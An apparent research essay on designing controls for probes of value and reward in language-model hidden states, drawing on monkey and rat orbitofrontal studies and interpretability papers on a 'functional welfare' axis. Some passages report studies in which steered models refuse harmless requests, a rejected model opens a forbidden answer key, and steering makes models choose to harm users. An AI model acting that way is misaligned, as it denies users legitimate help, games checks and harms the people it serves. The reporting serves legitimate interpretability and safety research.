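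The six rats first learned that an odour predicted two drops of chocolate or vanilla milk. The researchers then followed this odour with one of three new ones.

| New odour | Milk that follows | What the new odour can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Two drops, same flavour | Nothing new |
| Flavour | Two drops, other flavour | A new identity, no added value |
| Number | Three drops, same flavour | An extra drop and its value |

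A cell that encodes only value should respond to the number odour, and its response to the flavour odour should match its response to the blocked one. To check that the flavours had equal value, the researchers gave the rats bottles of both straight after the sessions and found no preference. To check that rats could tell the flavours apart, they let another group drink one flavour and then made them ill. Every rat in that group then drank less of that flavour but not of the other.

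In 135 of 460 cell recordings made over two days, firing increased in response to at least one odour. Of these, 43 responded to the flavour odour, the number odour or both, but not to all four odours. As a group, they fired about as strongly for the new flavour as for the extra drop, which a pure value signal can't explain. Another 55 responded to all four odours and fired more for the new ones than for the familiar one, especially on the first exposure, so they may encode salience.

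One behavioural result suggests that the flavour odour may have had some value. In a test without milk, the rats waited longer at the well after the flavour odour than after the blocked one, and about as long as after the number odour. The waiting could instead reflect an expectation of something specific.

McDannald and colleagues first wrote that features of the outcome could also explain the value signals in all the earlier studies, for instance if cells that seem to track the value of juice track its sweetness instead. Their *Correction* (September 2014) withdrew that claim for Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's experiment. If a cell adds 2 spikes for each unit of apple and 6 for each unit of grape, the ratio of its slopes is 3. In a session where the monkey values one unit of grape as much as two of apple, a value cell should have a ratio of 2, but a sweetness cell's ratio need not match the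 monkey's preference. Across sessions, the ratio did correlate with the relative value of the juices. McDannald and colleagues accepted that this rules out simple explanations in terms of features, but they left the result in rats unchanged.

The group's follow-up, *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues* (Lopatina, McDannald and colleagues, 2015), tested value more directly by keeping the flavour constant and having new odours predict a larger, smaller or unchanged drop of milk. Of 60 cells that responded to the odour for more milk, only 5 had responses ordered by the value of the three odours, no more than expected by chance. Another 19 responded only to the odour for more, and 16 responded alike to the odours for more and for less. Lopatina and colleagues also question the argument from slopes, because wanting something can change how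 it tastes, just as a cup of hot chocolate is a different experience on a ski slope than on a beach.

The results from monkeys and rats may both be right. The rat recordings came from early in learning, while monkeys usually train for a long time before recording starts. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai add that the orbitofrontal cortex may not correspond well between the species, since rats have separate cells for encoding the amount of food and the delay before it.

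Cells tuned to one outcome can make a probe appear to decode value when it doesn't. Suppose one number in a hidden state is 1 when a cue predicts more reward, and another is 1 when a cue predicts less. A linear probe with weights of +1 and −1 would output +1 for more, 0 for no change and −1 for less. It would rank these three cues perfectly even though neither number encodes value, but it would output 0 for any outcome that activates neither number, whatever that outcome's value. Researchers should therefore leave whole outcomes out of the training data, not just some of the prompts that mention them.

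With language models, the goods can be tasks on different topics. If the poems in a training set have utilities of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and the coding tasks have −0.5, −1 and −1.5, a probe that detects only the topic will correlate with utility at 0.93. A better set includes liked and disliked tasks on both topics. A probe for utility should give the same output for a poem and a coding task of equal utility, and different outputs for two poems of unequal utility.

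The blocking procedure is harder to copy in a model. It depends on the animal learning little about a second cue when the first already predicts the reward, but a model that reads a list of examples may associate the second cue with the reward anyway. A researcher would first have to show that blocking occurs in the model.

### Eighty-one places to look

If a monkey must always look left to get one juice, a cell that prepares the eye movement will seem to encode the juice. Grattan and Glimcher (2014), in *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, tested for this confound with 81 small lights spread across the field of view. On most trials, one light came on in one of three colours, each standing for a different drink, and the monkey had to look at the light to get the drink.

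They recorded 84 neurons in two monkeys and compared four models of how each neuron's firing varied with location: a peak around one location, a steady rise across the field, a difference between left and right, or no effect. The comparison penalised models with more parameters, which would otherwise fit better by chance. The model with no effect of location fitted most neurons best, although 65 per cent of them in one monkey and 54 per cent in the other distinguished between the drinks. The one exception was a period around the eye movement, when the model with a peak at one location fitted slightly better.

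This is good evidence that the cells don't encode the direction of the eye movement, but weaker evidence that they encode value. Grattan and Glimcher acknowledge that some cells may have responded to colour, because each drink always had the same colour. They also recorded too few free choices to sort the cells into offer-value, chosen-value and taste cells. Other laboratories have found location preferences in up to 28 per cent of orbitofrontal cells, though their recordings included neighbouring areas and their tasks were harder.

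An action can also have its own cost. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports recordings from 786 neurons in monkeys choosing between juices with different action costs. Responses typically did not depend on where an offer appeared. Some cells encoded the value of a particular juice, while others encoded the value of the high-cost or low-cost option. For a language model, writing a long answer could be the equivalent of a costly action, so a test of preference should vary the required length independently of the task.

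### Answer letters and option order

When a language model chooses between options, its action is usually a letter. Suppose a model has no preference between writing a poem and another task, but picks A 70 per cent of the time. If the poem is always A, the model will seem to prefer poems. Swapping the letters in half of the prompts brings the poem's share back to 50 per cent. Because A normally comes first, letter and position must be varied separately. Four versions of the prompt are enough, with the poem labelled A or B and listed first or second.

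Counterbalancing stops the letter from correlating with value across the data set, but the hidden state just before the answer may still encode both. Reading the state earlier is therefore safer, but monkey experiments show that a simple delay isn't always enough. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* describes a procedure in which two offers stay on the screen for one to two seconds before the targets for the eye movement appear beside them. Because the targets appear beside the offers, the monkey can already plan to look left during the delay, even though it can't respond yet.

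*Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex* uses a stricter design. The monkey first saw a picture that indicated what reward to expect, and only after a further 1.5 seconds saw a second picture that indicated whether to move a joystick left or right. The reward was either juice or an increase in the length of a bar that the monkey later exchanged for juice. Each type had four levels, and the monkeys valued each level of juice the same as the corresponding level of bar, so the task also separated value from reward type.

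A prompt can copy this by describing both tasks, adding a neutral sentence, and only then assigning the letters at random. Hidden states in the neutral sentence can't encode the answer letter because they depend only on earlier text. This is a stronger guarantee than a delay provides in an animal experiment.

The model may still have chosen the poem before the letter appears. To separate value from that choice, researchers can keep the chosen option constant and change the rejected one. If the model chooses a first offer of 3 points over a second offer of either 1 or 2 points, the choice and the chosen value are the same in both cases. A probe for the second offer's value should still distinguish 1 from 2.

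### A choice signal that came from averaging

Timing can also make a choice signal appear where none exists. Many theories treat a decision as a process that accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. A brain signal for this process should rise as the response approaches, and rise faster when the decision is easy. Electroencephalography studies have often found this pattern over the middle and back of the head.

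In *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024) recorded this activity while people chose between pairs of consumer goods. One signal tracked how much people liked the pair as a whole and was tied to the moment the goods appeared. Another tracked how difficult the choice was and was tied to the response, but it peaked more than half a second too early for accumulation. It was also larger for easy choices, while accumulation predicts the opposite before a response.

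They then examined whether activity tied to the stimulus could produce the usual pattern. Suppose every trial has an identical bump in activity 400 milliseconds after the goods appear. If people respond after 500, 600 or 800 milliseconds, the bump falls 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds before the response. Aligning the trials to the response and averaging them spreads the bumps into what looks like a gradual rise. In faster trials, the bumps lie closer together, so the rise looks steeper.

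Frömer and colleagues reanalysed four earlier data sets, all of which had the usual rise. When they fitted stimulus and response activity together in one model, no data set still had a significant accumulation signal tied to the response. In simulations, the method could recover real accumulation but sometimes assigned the signal to the stimulus instead. This error might explain the pattern in one data set, and another was ambiguous, so the reanalysis doesn't rule out accumulation in every case.

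The same artefact can occur when a language model reasons for varying lengths before it answers. Suppose a probe's output has one bump 50 tokens after the question, and the answers come after 60 to 200 tokens. If the outputs are aligned to the answer, the bumps fall 10 to 150 tokens before it, and their average can look like growing confidence in a choice. The regression should include both the distance from the question and the distance to the answer.

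### Choosing without values

All these designs assume there is a value to find. Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may usually choose without computing one. By value they mean a number on a common scale for how much an item is worth. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they need to, but propose that much behaviour comes from learning a policy, which means learning directly what to do.

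In one example, four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A system that learns values would store those four numbers. A system that learns a policy strengthens actions that turn out better than expected and weakens the others, so it might end with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses perfectly, but its strengths don't distinguish the action that earns one drop from the action that earns two. Partway through learning, the strengths might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. These correlate with the true values at 0.67, so a researcher could easily mistake them for a noisy value signal. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* shows that an analysis can mistakenly identify neurons that encode the probability of a choice as neurons that encode action values.

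A study by Palminteri and colleagues, described by Hayden and Niv, provides some evidence that people learn policies. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of another two brought punishments less often. Later they chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to take the punishing option, although its value was clearly lower. A policy explains this mistake, because that option had been the right choice in its original pair.

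Hayden and Niv also raise a problem of circularity. Researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value, and there is no independent way to check whether a neuron encodes value or that other influence.

Value theorists respond that recordings can provide such a standard. Shi and colleagues regard firing rates that vary linearly with inferred values as strong evidence that the brain computes those values. They also found a case where choice diverged from value. When monkeys saw two offers in sequence, they favoured the second. If being second made a juice more valuable, offer-value cells should have responded more strongly to it. They did not, and the bias appeared only later, when the monkeys compared the offers. This argument already assumes that offer-value cells measure value.

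Electrical stimulation provides causal evidence. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues applied a weak current while a monkey viewed one of two offers, which biased its choices as if that offer's value had changed. A strong current made choices more erratic. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison between offers without altering their values. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) still builds on the three cell types and this causal link. But stimulating cells that encode a tendency to choose an option would also bias choices towards it, so stimulation alone doesn't settle the dispute.

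Menu invariance, where the response to an option stays the same whatever the alternatives are, is better evidence for value, because how strongly a policy favors an option depends on the alternatives. Hayden and Niv reply that most studies find responses that do change with the alternatives. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute such changes to range adaptation, in which neurons adjust their responses to the range of values available.

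Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test based on addition. If two cues each promise 0.1 ml of juice, a value signal should respond to the new pair as it does to a single cue for 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had run this test. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues came close with bundles of juices, but they tested whether equally attractive bundles gave equal signals, which doesn't require the values of the parts to add.

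The objection is especially serious for language models. A model's next-token probabilities are a policy, and many reward-based training methods adjust them directly, so a model can learn to choose well without storing what each option is worth. The four actions can be rewritten as a prompt with options worth 1, 2, 3 and 3 points. A value signal should differ between the first two options, although the model should never choose either, and should be the same for the last two, even if the model always picks the third option.

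In the addition test, a language model can add 2 points and 3 points as plain arithmetic, so a hidden state that encodes 5 may represent just the number rather than how much the model values the points. A researcher could avoid this by using bundles of tasks. They would measure how much the model prefers each task alone, predict the value of a new pair, and compare the prediction with both the model's choices and the probe's output. The comparison should include the model's choices because two tasks may be worth less together than the sum of their separate values, as two identical poems probably are.

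### How well each design transfers

Separating value from the action transfers best. If the option letters are assigned only after the readout, the readout cannot reflect the answer token, and counterbalancing controls for option order. The readout could still reflect the choice itself, and ruling that out requires varying the rejected option as well.

The trade-off design transfers well to models with stable preferences. Opus 4 would be a reasonable subject. Sonnet 3.7 would not, because it is nearly indifferent to everything, so its indifference points would mean little. Since the experimenter states the point amounts as numbers, the probe might decode those numbers rather than value, so its readings also have to match the model's choices between tasks that carry no points.

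Devaluation tests transfer to models only if the prompts are mirrored and a second outcome keeps its value. The model's choices must also change along with the probe's output. Reversals are easier to balance and are the better first test for separating an outcome's value from its identity.

The unblocking procedure transfers least well to models, because a model may not learn from a prompt in the way that blocking requires. But its central comparison, between outcomes that differ in kind but not in value, doesn't depend on such learning and suits preference probes especially well. For probes of expected success, the equivalent is to compare questions from different subjects that the model answers correctly equally often.

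## Checking whether a reward direction encodes sentiment or agreement

Tasks with equal utility and questions with equal success rates can still differ in tone. People usually describe good outcomes in positive words and bad ones in negative words, as when an acceptance letter contains "delighted" and a rejection letter contains "regret". A probe trained on natural text can therefore distinguish good outcomes from bad ones by detecting tone.

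Suppose 90 per cent of the good outcomes in a data set are described in positive words and 90 per cent of the bad ones in negative words. A probe that reads only tone would have an AUROC of 0.90. Testing it on held-out texts from the same source won't reveal that it is reading tone rather than outcome. On texts where the two conflict, such as good news in negative words, its AUROC would be 0.

Agreement is a related confound. If a researcher labels correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, a probe trained on these labels may detect only whether the model agrees with a statement. Agreement differs from value, because a model can agree that something terrible has happened, but few training sets separate the two.

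### A maze made of office supplies

In the preprint *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to keep tone out of the training by building mazes from emoji with no obvious emotional associations. In one version, a triangular ruler brought a reward, a card index brought a punishment, and receipts marked the ordinary path. The researchers call these tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but only for readers. At each step the model chose one of four compass directions. According to Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, Gold was worth +20, Mold −10 and each step on the path −0.1.

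After training the models by reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the hidden states for moves that led to each kind of tile. The reward vector is the average for Gold minus the mean of the averages for Mold and Path. They calculated the punishment vector the same way, with Gold and Mold swapped.

An emoji might carry an unnoticed tone, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the rewarded and punished emoji swapped and found the same effects. If the direction had encoded something pleasant about rulers, it would have changed sign. The results also held across model families, model sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms, and whether training changed all the weights or only a small added set.

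The reward and punishment vectors point in nearly opposite directions, partly because of how the researchers calculated them. The same calculation can give partly opposed vectors for groups that are neither good nor bad, such as sentences about apples, pears and plums. If the three groups' averages are equally far apart, subtracting from each average the mean of the other two gives vectors with a cosine of −0.5 between any pair, where −1 means opposite and 0 means at right angles.

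| Model in Africa's replication | Cosine of reward and punishment vectors |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B, early in training | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, later in training | −0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, which did not master the maze | +0.09 |

The result for Qwen3-4B is unremarkable by itself against a baseline of −0.5. The result for Qwen3-14B is much stronger and close to the −0.85 that Africa gives for the original study. It also changed during training while the emoji stayed the same, so the identity of the emoji can't explain the change. Identity does matter in the early layers, where the cosine was strongly negative in every model, so the table uses averages over later layers.

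Han also reports that the vectors remain opposed when the researchers subtract only the Path average from each. Three equally distinct groups would then give a cosine of +0.5, so this check is more convincing than the original calculation. The result suggests that ordinary steps lie between reward and punishment, as they should on a signed scale.

### What the maze vectors do outside the maze

The vectors describe more than mazes. When the researchers passed the punishment vector through the model's output matrix, the result favoured words for failure and impossibility. They also compared the maze vectors with directions for emotion concepts. Vectors extracted before maze training barely separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, but those extracted afterwards separated them clearly. Since the maze contained no emotional language, training must have connected its rewards to something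 the models had learned elsewhere.

On mathematics problems and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, hidden states also lay further along the reward vector when the model answered correctly and further along the punishment vector when it answered wrongly. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so the researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared correct and wrong answers within each bin, and the difference remained.

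This control works best with narrow bins. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.6 and half have 0.8, and the model is right exactly that often. The correct answers then have an average confidence of 0.71 and the wrong ones 0.67, so a signal that encoded only confidence would still differ slightly between correct and wrong answers in the same bin. Adding exact confidence to a regression would remove this difference if confidence affects the signal linearly.

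The researchers then steered models with the vectors on four kinds of task unrelated to mazes. Adding the punishment vector made the models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, backtrack excessively in their reasoning, and refuse harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. A direction for cheerful wording might explain the change in self-descriptions, but it wouldn't obviously change how often a model abandons a line of reasoning.

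Vectors from a maze-trained model had the same effects in the original model, which had not been trained on the maze. The researchers also found the effects in models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Training in the maze therefore seems to link the tiles to an existing direction. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that the evidence for the axis's influence on behaviour comes from steering, and that states arising naturally in a conversation tend to have weaker effects.

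### Progress towards a goal, or good and bad in general

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov think the axis tracks progress towards the model's goals. It could instead be a general good–bad axis, which would respond to a stranger's good fortune or a happy ending as readily as to the model's own success.

The correctness results favour the goal interpretation, because a correct answer to an algebra problem isn't cheerful in any ordinary sense. A result from inside the maze also favours it. The axis tracked success in trained models but not in untrained ones, which have no learned preference for the ruler over the card index.

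A general good–bad axis would explain the direction's alignment with emotion concepts, and its presence in models with only pretraining, at least as well as a reward signal would. Such a model has not been trained to pursue goals of its own, but its training text includes many stories in which characters succeed and fail. It could have learned to represent how things are going for whichever character it is writing about.

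*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the conference version of the study, reports that the effects largely persist under supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates examples and receives no rewards. The axis therefore can't come only from reward. This doesn't settle whether the goal interpretation is right, because a model that imitates successful play may learn a goal or may learn only that some moves are right and others wrong.

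Because of imitation, the vectors may also partly separate expected moves from unexpected ones, since a well-trained model assigns higher probability to moves towards Gold than to moves towards Mold. A model might also show uncertainty and backtracking after making a move it represents as a mistake. Comparing equally probable moves with different rewards would test this.

The maze doesn't show whether the axis encodes the size of a reward either. When a reader asked whether the vectors followed a run's total reward, Han replied that this was not yet known but expected them to separate high-reward runs from low-reward ones. Because of the step penalty, a run that reaches Gold in 5 steps earns 19.5 and one that takes 20 steps earns 18. But this 1.5-point difference is small compared with the 30 points between Gold and Mold, and longer runs also contain more text, so reward size is confounded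 with text length.

Jhaveri and colleagues object to the name "functional welfare" for a different reason. A model that represents itself as failing might cheat, give up or become more cautious, so we can predict little about its behaviour from that representation. They reserve the term for behaviour that resembles welfare and varies with the model's estimate of its progress. Their objection is to calling the axis welfare, not to using it as a reward signal, since a reward probe is meant to measure how well things are going, whatever the model does in response.

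To separate progress from truth, a researcher could tell the model that it earns a point for each wrong answer, and check that it starts giving wrong answers on purpose. If the axis tracks progress toward the model's goals, the reading along it should be higher after a deliberate error that earns a point than after a correct answer that earns nothing. If the reading is still higher after correct answers, the axis tracks truth or agreement.

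### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) give good reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, they found a single direction, which they call the valence-assent axis, involved in judging both what is good and what is true.

They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. They extracted the axis from 134 statements, roughly balanced between ones the model supported and ones it opposed. The first principal component of the hidden states just before the answer, in layer 28 of 48, explained 26.3 per cent of the variance. A statement's position on this component had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision.

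The researchers extracted two more axes in the same way. For a valence axis, the model classified 80 words as positive or negative. For a truth axis, it judged claims about the alphabet, such as "a" coming before "b", as right or wrong. Positions on the original axis correlated at 0.964 with positions on the valence axis and at 0.995 with those on the truth axis.

The directions themselves are less similar than the positions on them. Lu and colleagues found that the directions correlated at only 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth. This is because each set of stimuli varies mostly in one way, which makes the positions agree more closely. For example, if two directions are 56 degrees apart and the stimuli vary ten times as much along the line midway between them as at right angles to it, the positions on the two directions correlate at 0.99. If the stimuli varied equally in both ways, the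 correlation would be 0.56.

| Comparison with the value-judgment axis | Qwen2.5-14B: positions | Qwen2.5-14B: directions | Eight models: positions | Eight models: directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word valence | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.33–0.68 |
| Truth of alphabet claims | 0.995 | 0.640 | 0.74–1.00 | 0.38–0.80 |

The directions overlap substantially, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would correlate at close to zero. But each could still carry information specific to valence or truth. To separate valence from truth, a researcher needs stimuli that vary in both, such as true statements about bad events.

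The order of the answers could also explain the overlap. In the two-choice prompts for value statements, headlines, word valence and alphabet claims, the affirmative answer always came first (support before oppose, positive before negative, right before wrong). A direction that encoded "choose the first option" could therefore have appeared in all of them. Two results count against this explanation. When the researchers steered the model while it rated statements from 0 to 9, its ratings moved as expected. In another task, the model chose between two words, and the researchers counterbalanced their order. Steering made it favour the positive word in pairs like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on pairs like "apple" and "banana".

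Anything the axis encodes about truth is closer to the model's opinion than to the facts. Lu and colleagues used positions on the axis to predict either the model's own answers about the alphabet or the correct answers.

| Model | AUROC for the model's answers | AUROC for the correct answers | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
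| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In seven of the eight models, the model's own answers were easier to predict than the truth. The exception was the largest model, whose axis separated true from false claims almost perfectly even though the model answered 22 per cent of them wrongly. In that model, the axis therefore can't be a simple readout of the answer the model is about to give.

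Steering along the axis also changed the reasoning behind an answer. When the researchers pushed Qwen2.5-14B towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it generated the argument that "i" comes before "h". More generally, pushing the model towards a wrong answer made a consistent but false argument more likely. A reward direction with the same effect might therefore raise expressed confidence by making the model agree with its own output, without changing any estimate of reward.

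Overlap between the maze axis and the valence-assent axis would explain several of the maze results, including the higher readings for correct answers and the uncertainty caused by the punishment vector. But the maze axis tracks correctness beyond confidence, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation because confidence already reflects how strongly a model endorses its answer. A researcher could measure the overlap by extracting both axes from one model and comparing their directions and positions.

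### When moral value leaks into grammar and price

Neuroscientists who study choice have long proposed that the brain has a common currency, a shared neural code for comparing things like money, food and company. A shared axis in a language model might serve the same purpose. But a person who compares a watch with a good deed can still say what the watch costs. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models also keep different kinds of value separate.

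They began with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each one in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. For a second set, they added an irrelevant object to each action at four price levels, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega worn by a nurse at a kidney donation. Each set had 68 sentences. People's morality ratings correlated at only 0.05 with their grammar ratings, and also at only 0.05 with the objects' retail prices.

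Many models mixed the judgments together. Asked to rate grammar on a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects. The table shows how strongly each model's ratings correlated with the quantity it was supposed to rate and with people's moral ratings.

| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar | Grammar ratings: with human morality | Price ratings: with actual price | Price ratings: with human morality |
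|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Morality influenced the models' ratings of grammar and price, but grammatical errors and prices barely affected their moral ratings, which correlated with human ones at 0.91 or above. Larger models weren't consistently better, although models from the same family tended to be alike.

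The grammar result is easier to interpret than the price result because people rated the same sentences for grammar. For price, the researchers compared the models with retail prices, on a scale where −10 meant close to $0 and +10 meant more than $1 million. If a model treats that scale as linear, it should rate a $7,500 watch at −9.85 and a $25 one at almost −10. Price then hardly changes the rating, so other influences could have a larger relative effect. A model might also have rated the economic value of the whole scene, including the deed.

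Cho and colleagues report that sentiment doesn't explain the link between morality and price, even though moral wrongs are unpleasant to read about. The rarity of the sentences and the familiarity of the brands don't explain it either. Controlling for tone is therefore not enough, because a reward probe could pass a sentiment test and still respond to whether the people in a text behave well.

The researchers found the same confusion in the hidden states. They extracted a vector for each kind of value, for example by subtracting the average hidden state for 48 harmful actions from the average for 48 virtuous ones. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, positions along the morality and grammar vectors correlated at 0.75. Positions along the morality and price vectors correlated positively in early layers but at −0.80 in layer 17. A probe for moral value could therefore rank prices in opposite orders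 at different layers.

Reversing the hidden states' component along the morality vector raised the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. It also improved the model's grammar ratings. The moral information was therefore interfering with both kinds of judgment.

These results limit what we can conclude when a probe generalises. If a probe trained on rewards for good code also predicts which essays people prefer, the model may have a common scale for value. But we would see the same result if the probe detected morality and the preferred essays happened to be more moral. To distinguish these explanations, the new test set has to vary each kind of goodness separately, as the sentences about watches and kidneys did.

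### Valence without words, and whose valence it is

Tone can't explain a difference between two runs on identical text. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used this to separate valence in the text from valence in the hidden states. They had a model write short passages about two meaningless "zones", with six turns per zone. The model then processed the text again while the researchers added a positive or negative valence vector to its hidden states, only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking the model which zone to continue in.

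The model's choice could still depend on the altered states of those earlier tokens. Positive vectors made the zone more attractive and negative vectors made it less attractive, in proportion to steering strength. Random vectors had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

A valence signal in the hidden states can therefore influence choices independently of the words. But the researchers built their vector from passages about feelings such as contentment and dread, so it may be closer to the concept of a pleasant experience than to a payoff. They also found that the vector had almost no influence on choice in the base version of OLMo-2-32B, which suggests that a model can represent valence before that representation affects its choices. The influence appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a training stage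 in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

Jhaveri and colleagues provide some evidence from unsteered behaviour. They rejected Gemma-3-27B's answers seven times in a row and then gave it a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key. The model misbehaved in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Probes for frustration and desperation, trained on separate stories about setbacks, predicted when it would misbehave. An increase of one standard deviation in either readout was associated with about 31 per cent higher odds of misbehaviour, enough to raise a probability of 65 per cent to 71 per cent. A second model's rating of how frustrated the replies sounded did not predict misbehaviour. The probes therefore detected something that the visible tone did not convey, at least in this one model and in situations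 that all involved rejection.

Neither experiment shows that the valence is the model's own. Berg and Kaiser found an effect of about the same size when the steered passages described another person's visit to the zone. The steering also changed the model's predictions for a third person who had never been to either zone. The model seems to have treated the valence as a property of the place, as expected from a general good–bad axis.

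Other directions may be more selective. A study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a "pain direction" in 25 open models that responded to harm aimed at the model but not at the user. Steering along it raised the share of choices that harmed the user from 0–4 per cent to 25–75 per cent. A fear vector of the same length had no such effect, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the increase. A model may well contain both a direction for bad things in general and one for bad things that happen to itself, and a reward probe could find either.

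### Crossing tone with payoff

A test of a reward probe should pair good news with gloomy words and bad news with cheerful ones. The simplest way is to announce the result without stating the payoff. For example, a prompt can describe a square contract that pays 5 points if a coin lands heads and loses 5 if it lands tails, and a circle contract that does the reverse. The prompt then specifies which contract the model holds and gives the result of the toss.

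| Contract | Announcement | Tone | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | "Hooray, the coin landed heads." | Cheerful | +5 |
| Square | "Alas, the coin landed heads." | Gloomy | +5 |
| Circle | "Hooray, the coin landed heads." | Cheerful | −5 |
| Circle | "Alas, the coin landed heads." | Gloomy | −5 |

The other half of the prompts announce tails, which reverses the payoffs, so neither the shape nor the side of the coin predicts whether the model wins. Each prompt should also state that the announcer picks a mood at random. Otherwise, a gloomy announcement could suggest that somebody has lost.

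A coin is a better subject than a harvest or an illness because a coin landing heads harms nobody. "The harvest failed" sounds gloomy and is also bad news for the farmers, so an effect of these words could come from their tone or from a general good–bad axis.

As in the lottery prompts, a neutral sentence follows each announcement, and the researcher records the probe's output at that sentence's last token. Averaging over the whole prompt would include the cheerful and gloomy words in the measurement. Before measuring, the researcher should check that a text-only sentiment classifier predicts the payoff no better than chance, and that the model can correctly report how many points it has won or lost. If it can't, the probe may follow tone only because the model failed to apply the rules.

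Suppose the average outputs are 3 for a cheerful win, −1 for a gloomy win, 1 for a cheerful loss and −3 for a gloomy loss. Changing a loss to a win raises the output by 2 whatever the tone, while changing gloomy words to cheerful ones raises it by 4 whatever the payoff. Tone therefore has twice the effect of payoff. Without noise, the AUROC is still 0.75 for all wins against all losses, but it is 0 for gloomy wins against cheerful losses. Researchers should report the second figure separately, because the overall AUROC can hide the effect of tone.

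To test whose payoff the probe tracks, researchers can have half of the prompts give the contract to a stranger, Mira, whose result doesn't affect the model. A probe for the model's own goals should stay near neutral in these prompts, while a general good–bad axis should respond to Mira's wins as it does to the model's. If Mira is instead the model's opponent, and the model loses whatever she wins, a goal signal should fall when she wins and a signal for how things are going for her should rise.

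The stranger should not be the user, because developers train assistants to help users, and a user's win may count as progress towards the model's own goals. The word "you" is also ambiguous, because the model may treat the contract holder as a character it is playing. Telling the same story about a named protagonist would show whether the probe tracks outcomes for the main character of any text.

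Testing for agreement requires one more factor, the wording of the question. If every prompt ended with "Did you gain points?", the model would answer "yes" after every win and "no" after every loss. Half of the prompts should ask "Did you lose points?", so that "yes" is equally common after wins and losses. When Mira holds the contract, the question is about Mira's points. Two payoffs, two tones, two contract holders and two questions give 16 combinations. For this test, the researcher reads the hidden state just before the answer, where a signal for agreement should be strongest.

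Probes of expected success need a different version of this check, because correct answers are both true and rewarded. The researcher can reverse the scoring so that wrong answers earn the points, as suggested for the maze axis. A reward model scores whole replies, so the researcher should compare a useful reply in a flat or gloomy tone with a useless one in a cheerful tone.

### What each result would mean

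| What the probe's output follows | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Cheerful or gloomy wording, but not the payoff | Sentiment |
| The answer "yes", whichever question the prompt asks | Agreement |
| Wins by the model and by Mira alike | A general good–bad axis |
| The model's own wins, but not Mira's | How well the model's goals are going |
| Both tone and the model's payoff | A mixture, with weights the researcher can estimate |
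| None of these | Unclear, because the probe may not work on such prompts |

A probe that responds only to tone may still be useful for detecting unhappy customers, but it isn't a reward probe. One that responds to "yes" needs tests with other answer words, since it could be detecting either agreement or the token itself.

A general good–bad axis is harder to judge because the right result depends on what the probe is for. Responding to Mira's wins is correct if the probe is meant to measure how pleasant a described situation is, but it disqualifies a probe meant to reveal what the model is trying to achieve. The maze axis has not yet been tested on someone else's wins. Using emoji kept tone out of its training, but every reward in the maze went to the model, so the training did not separate the model's rewards from anyone else's.

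If the output tracks only the model's own wins, comparing contracts worth 1 and 5 points would show whether the output varies with the number of points or only indicates whether the model won.

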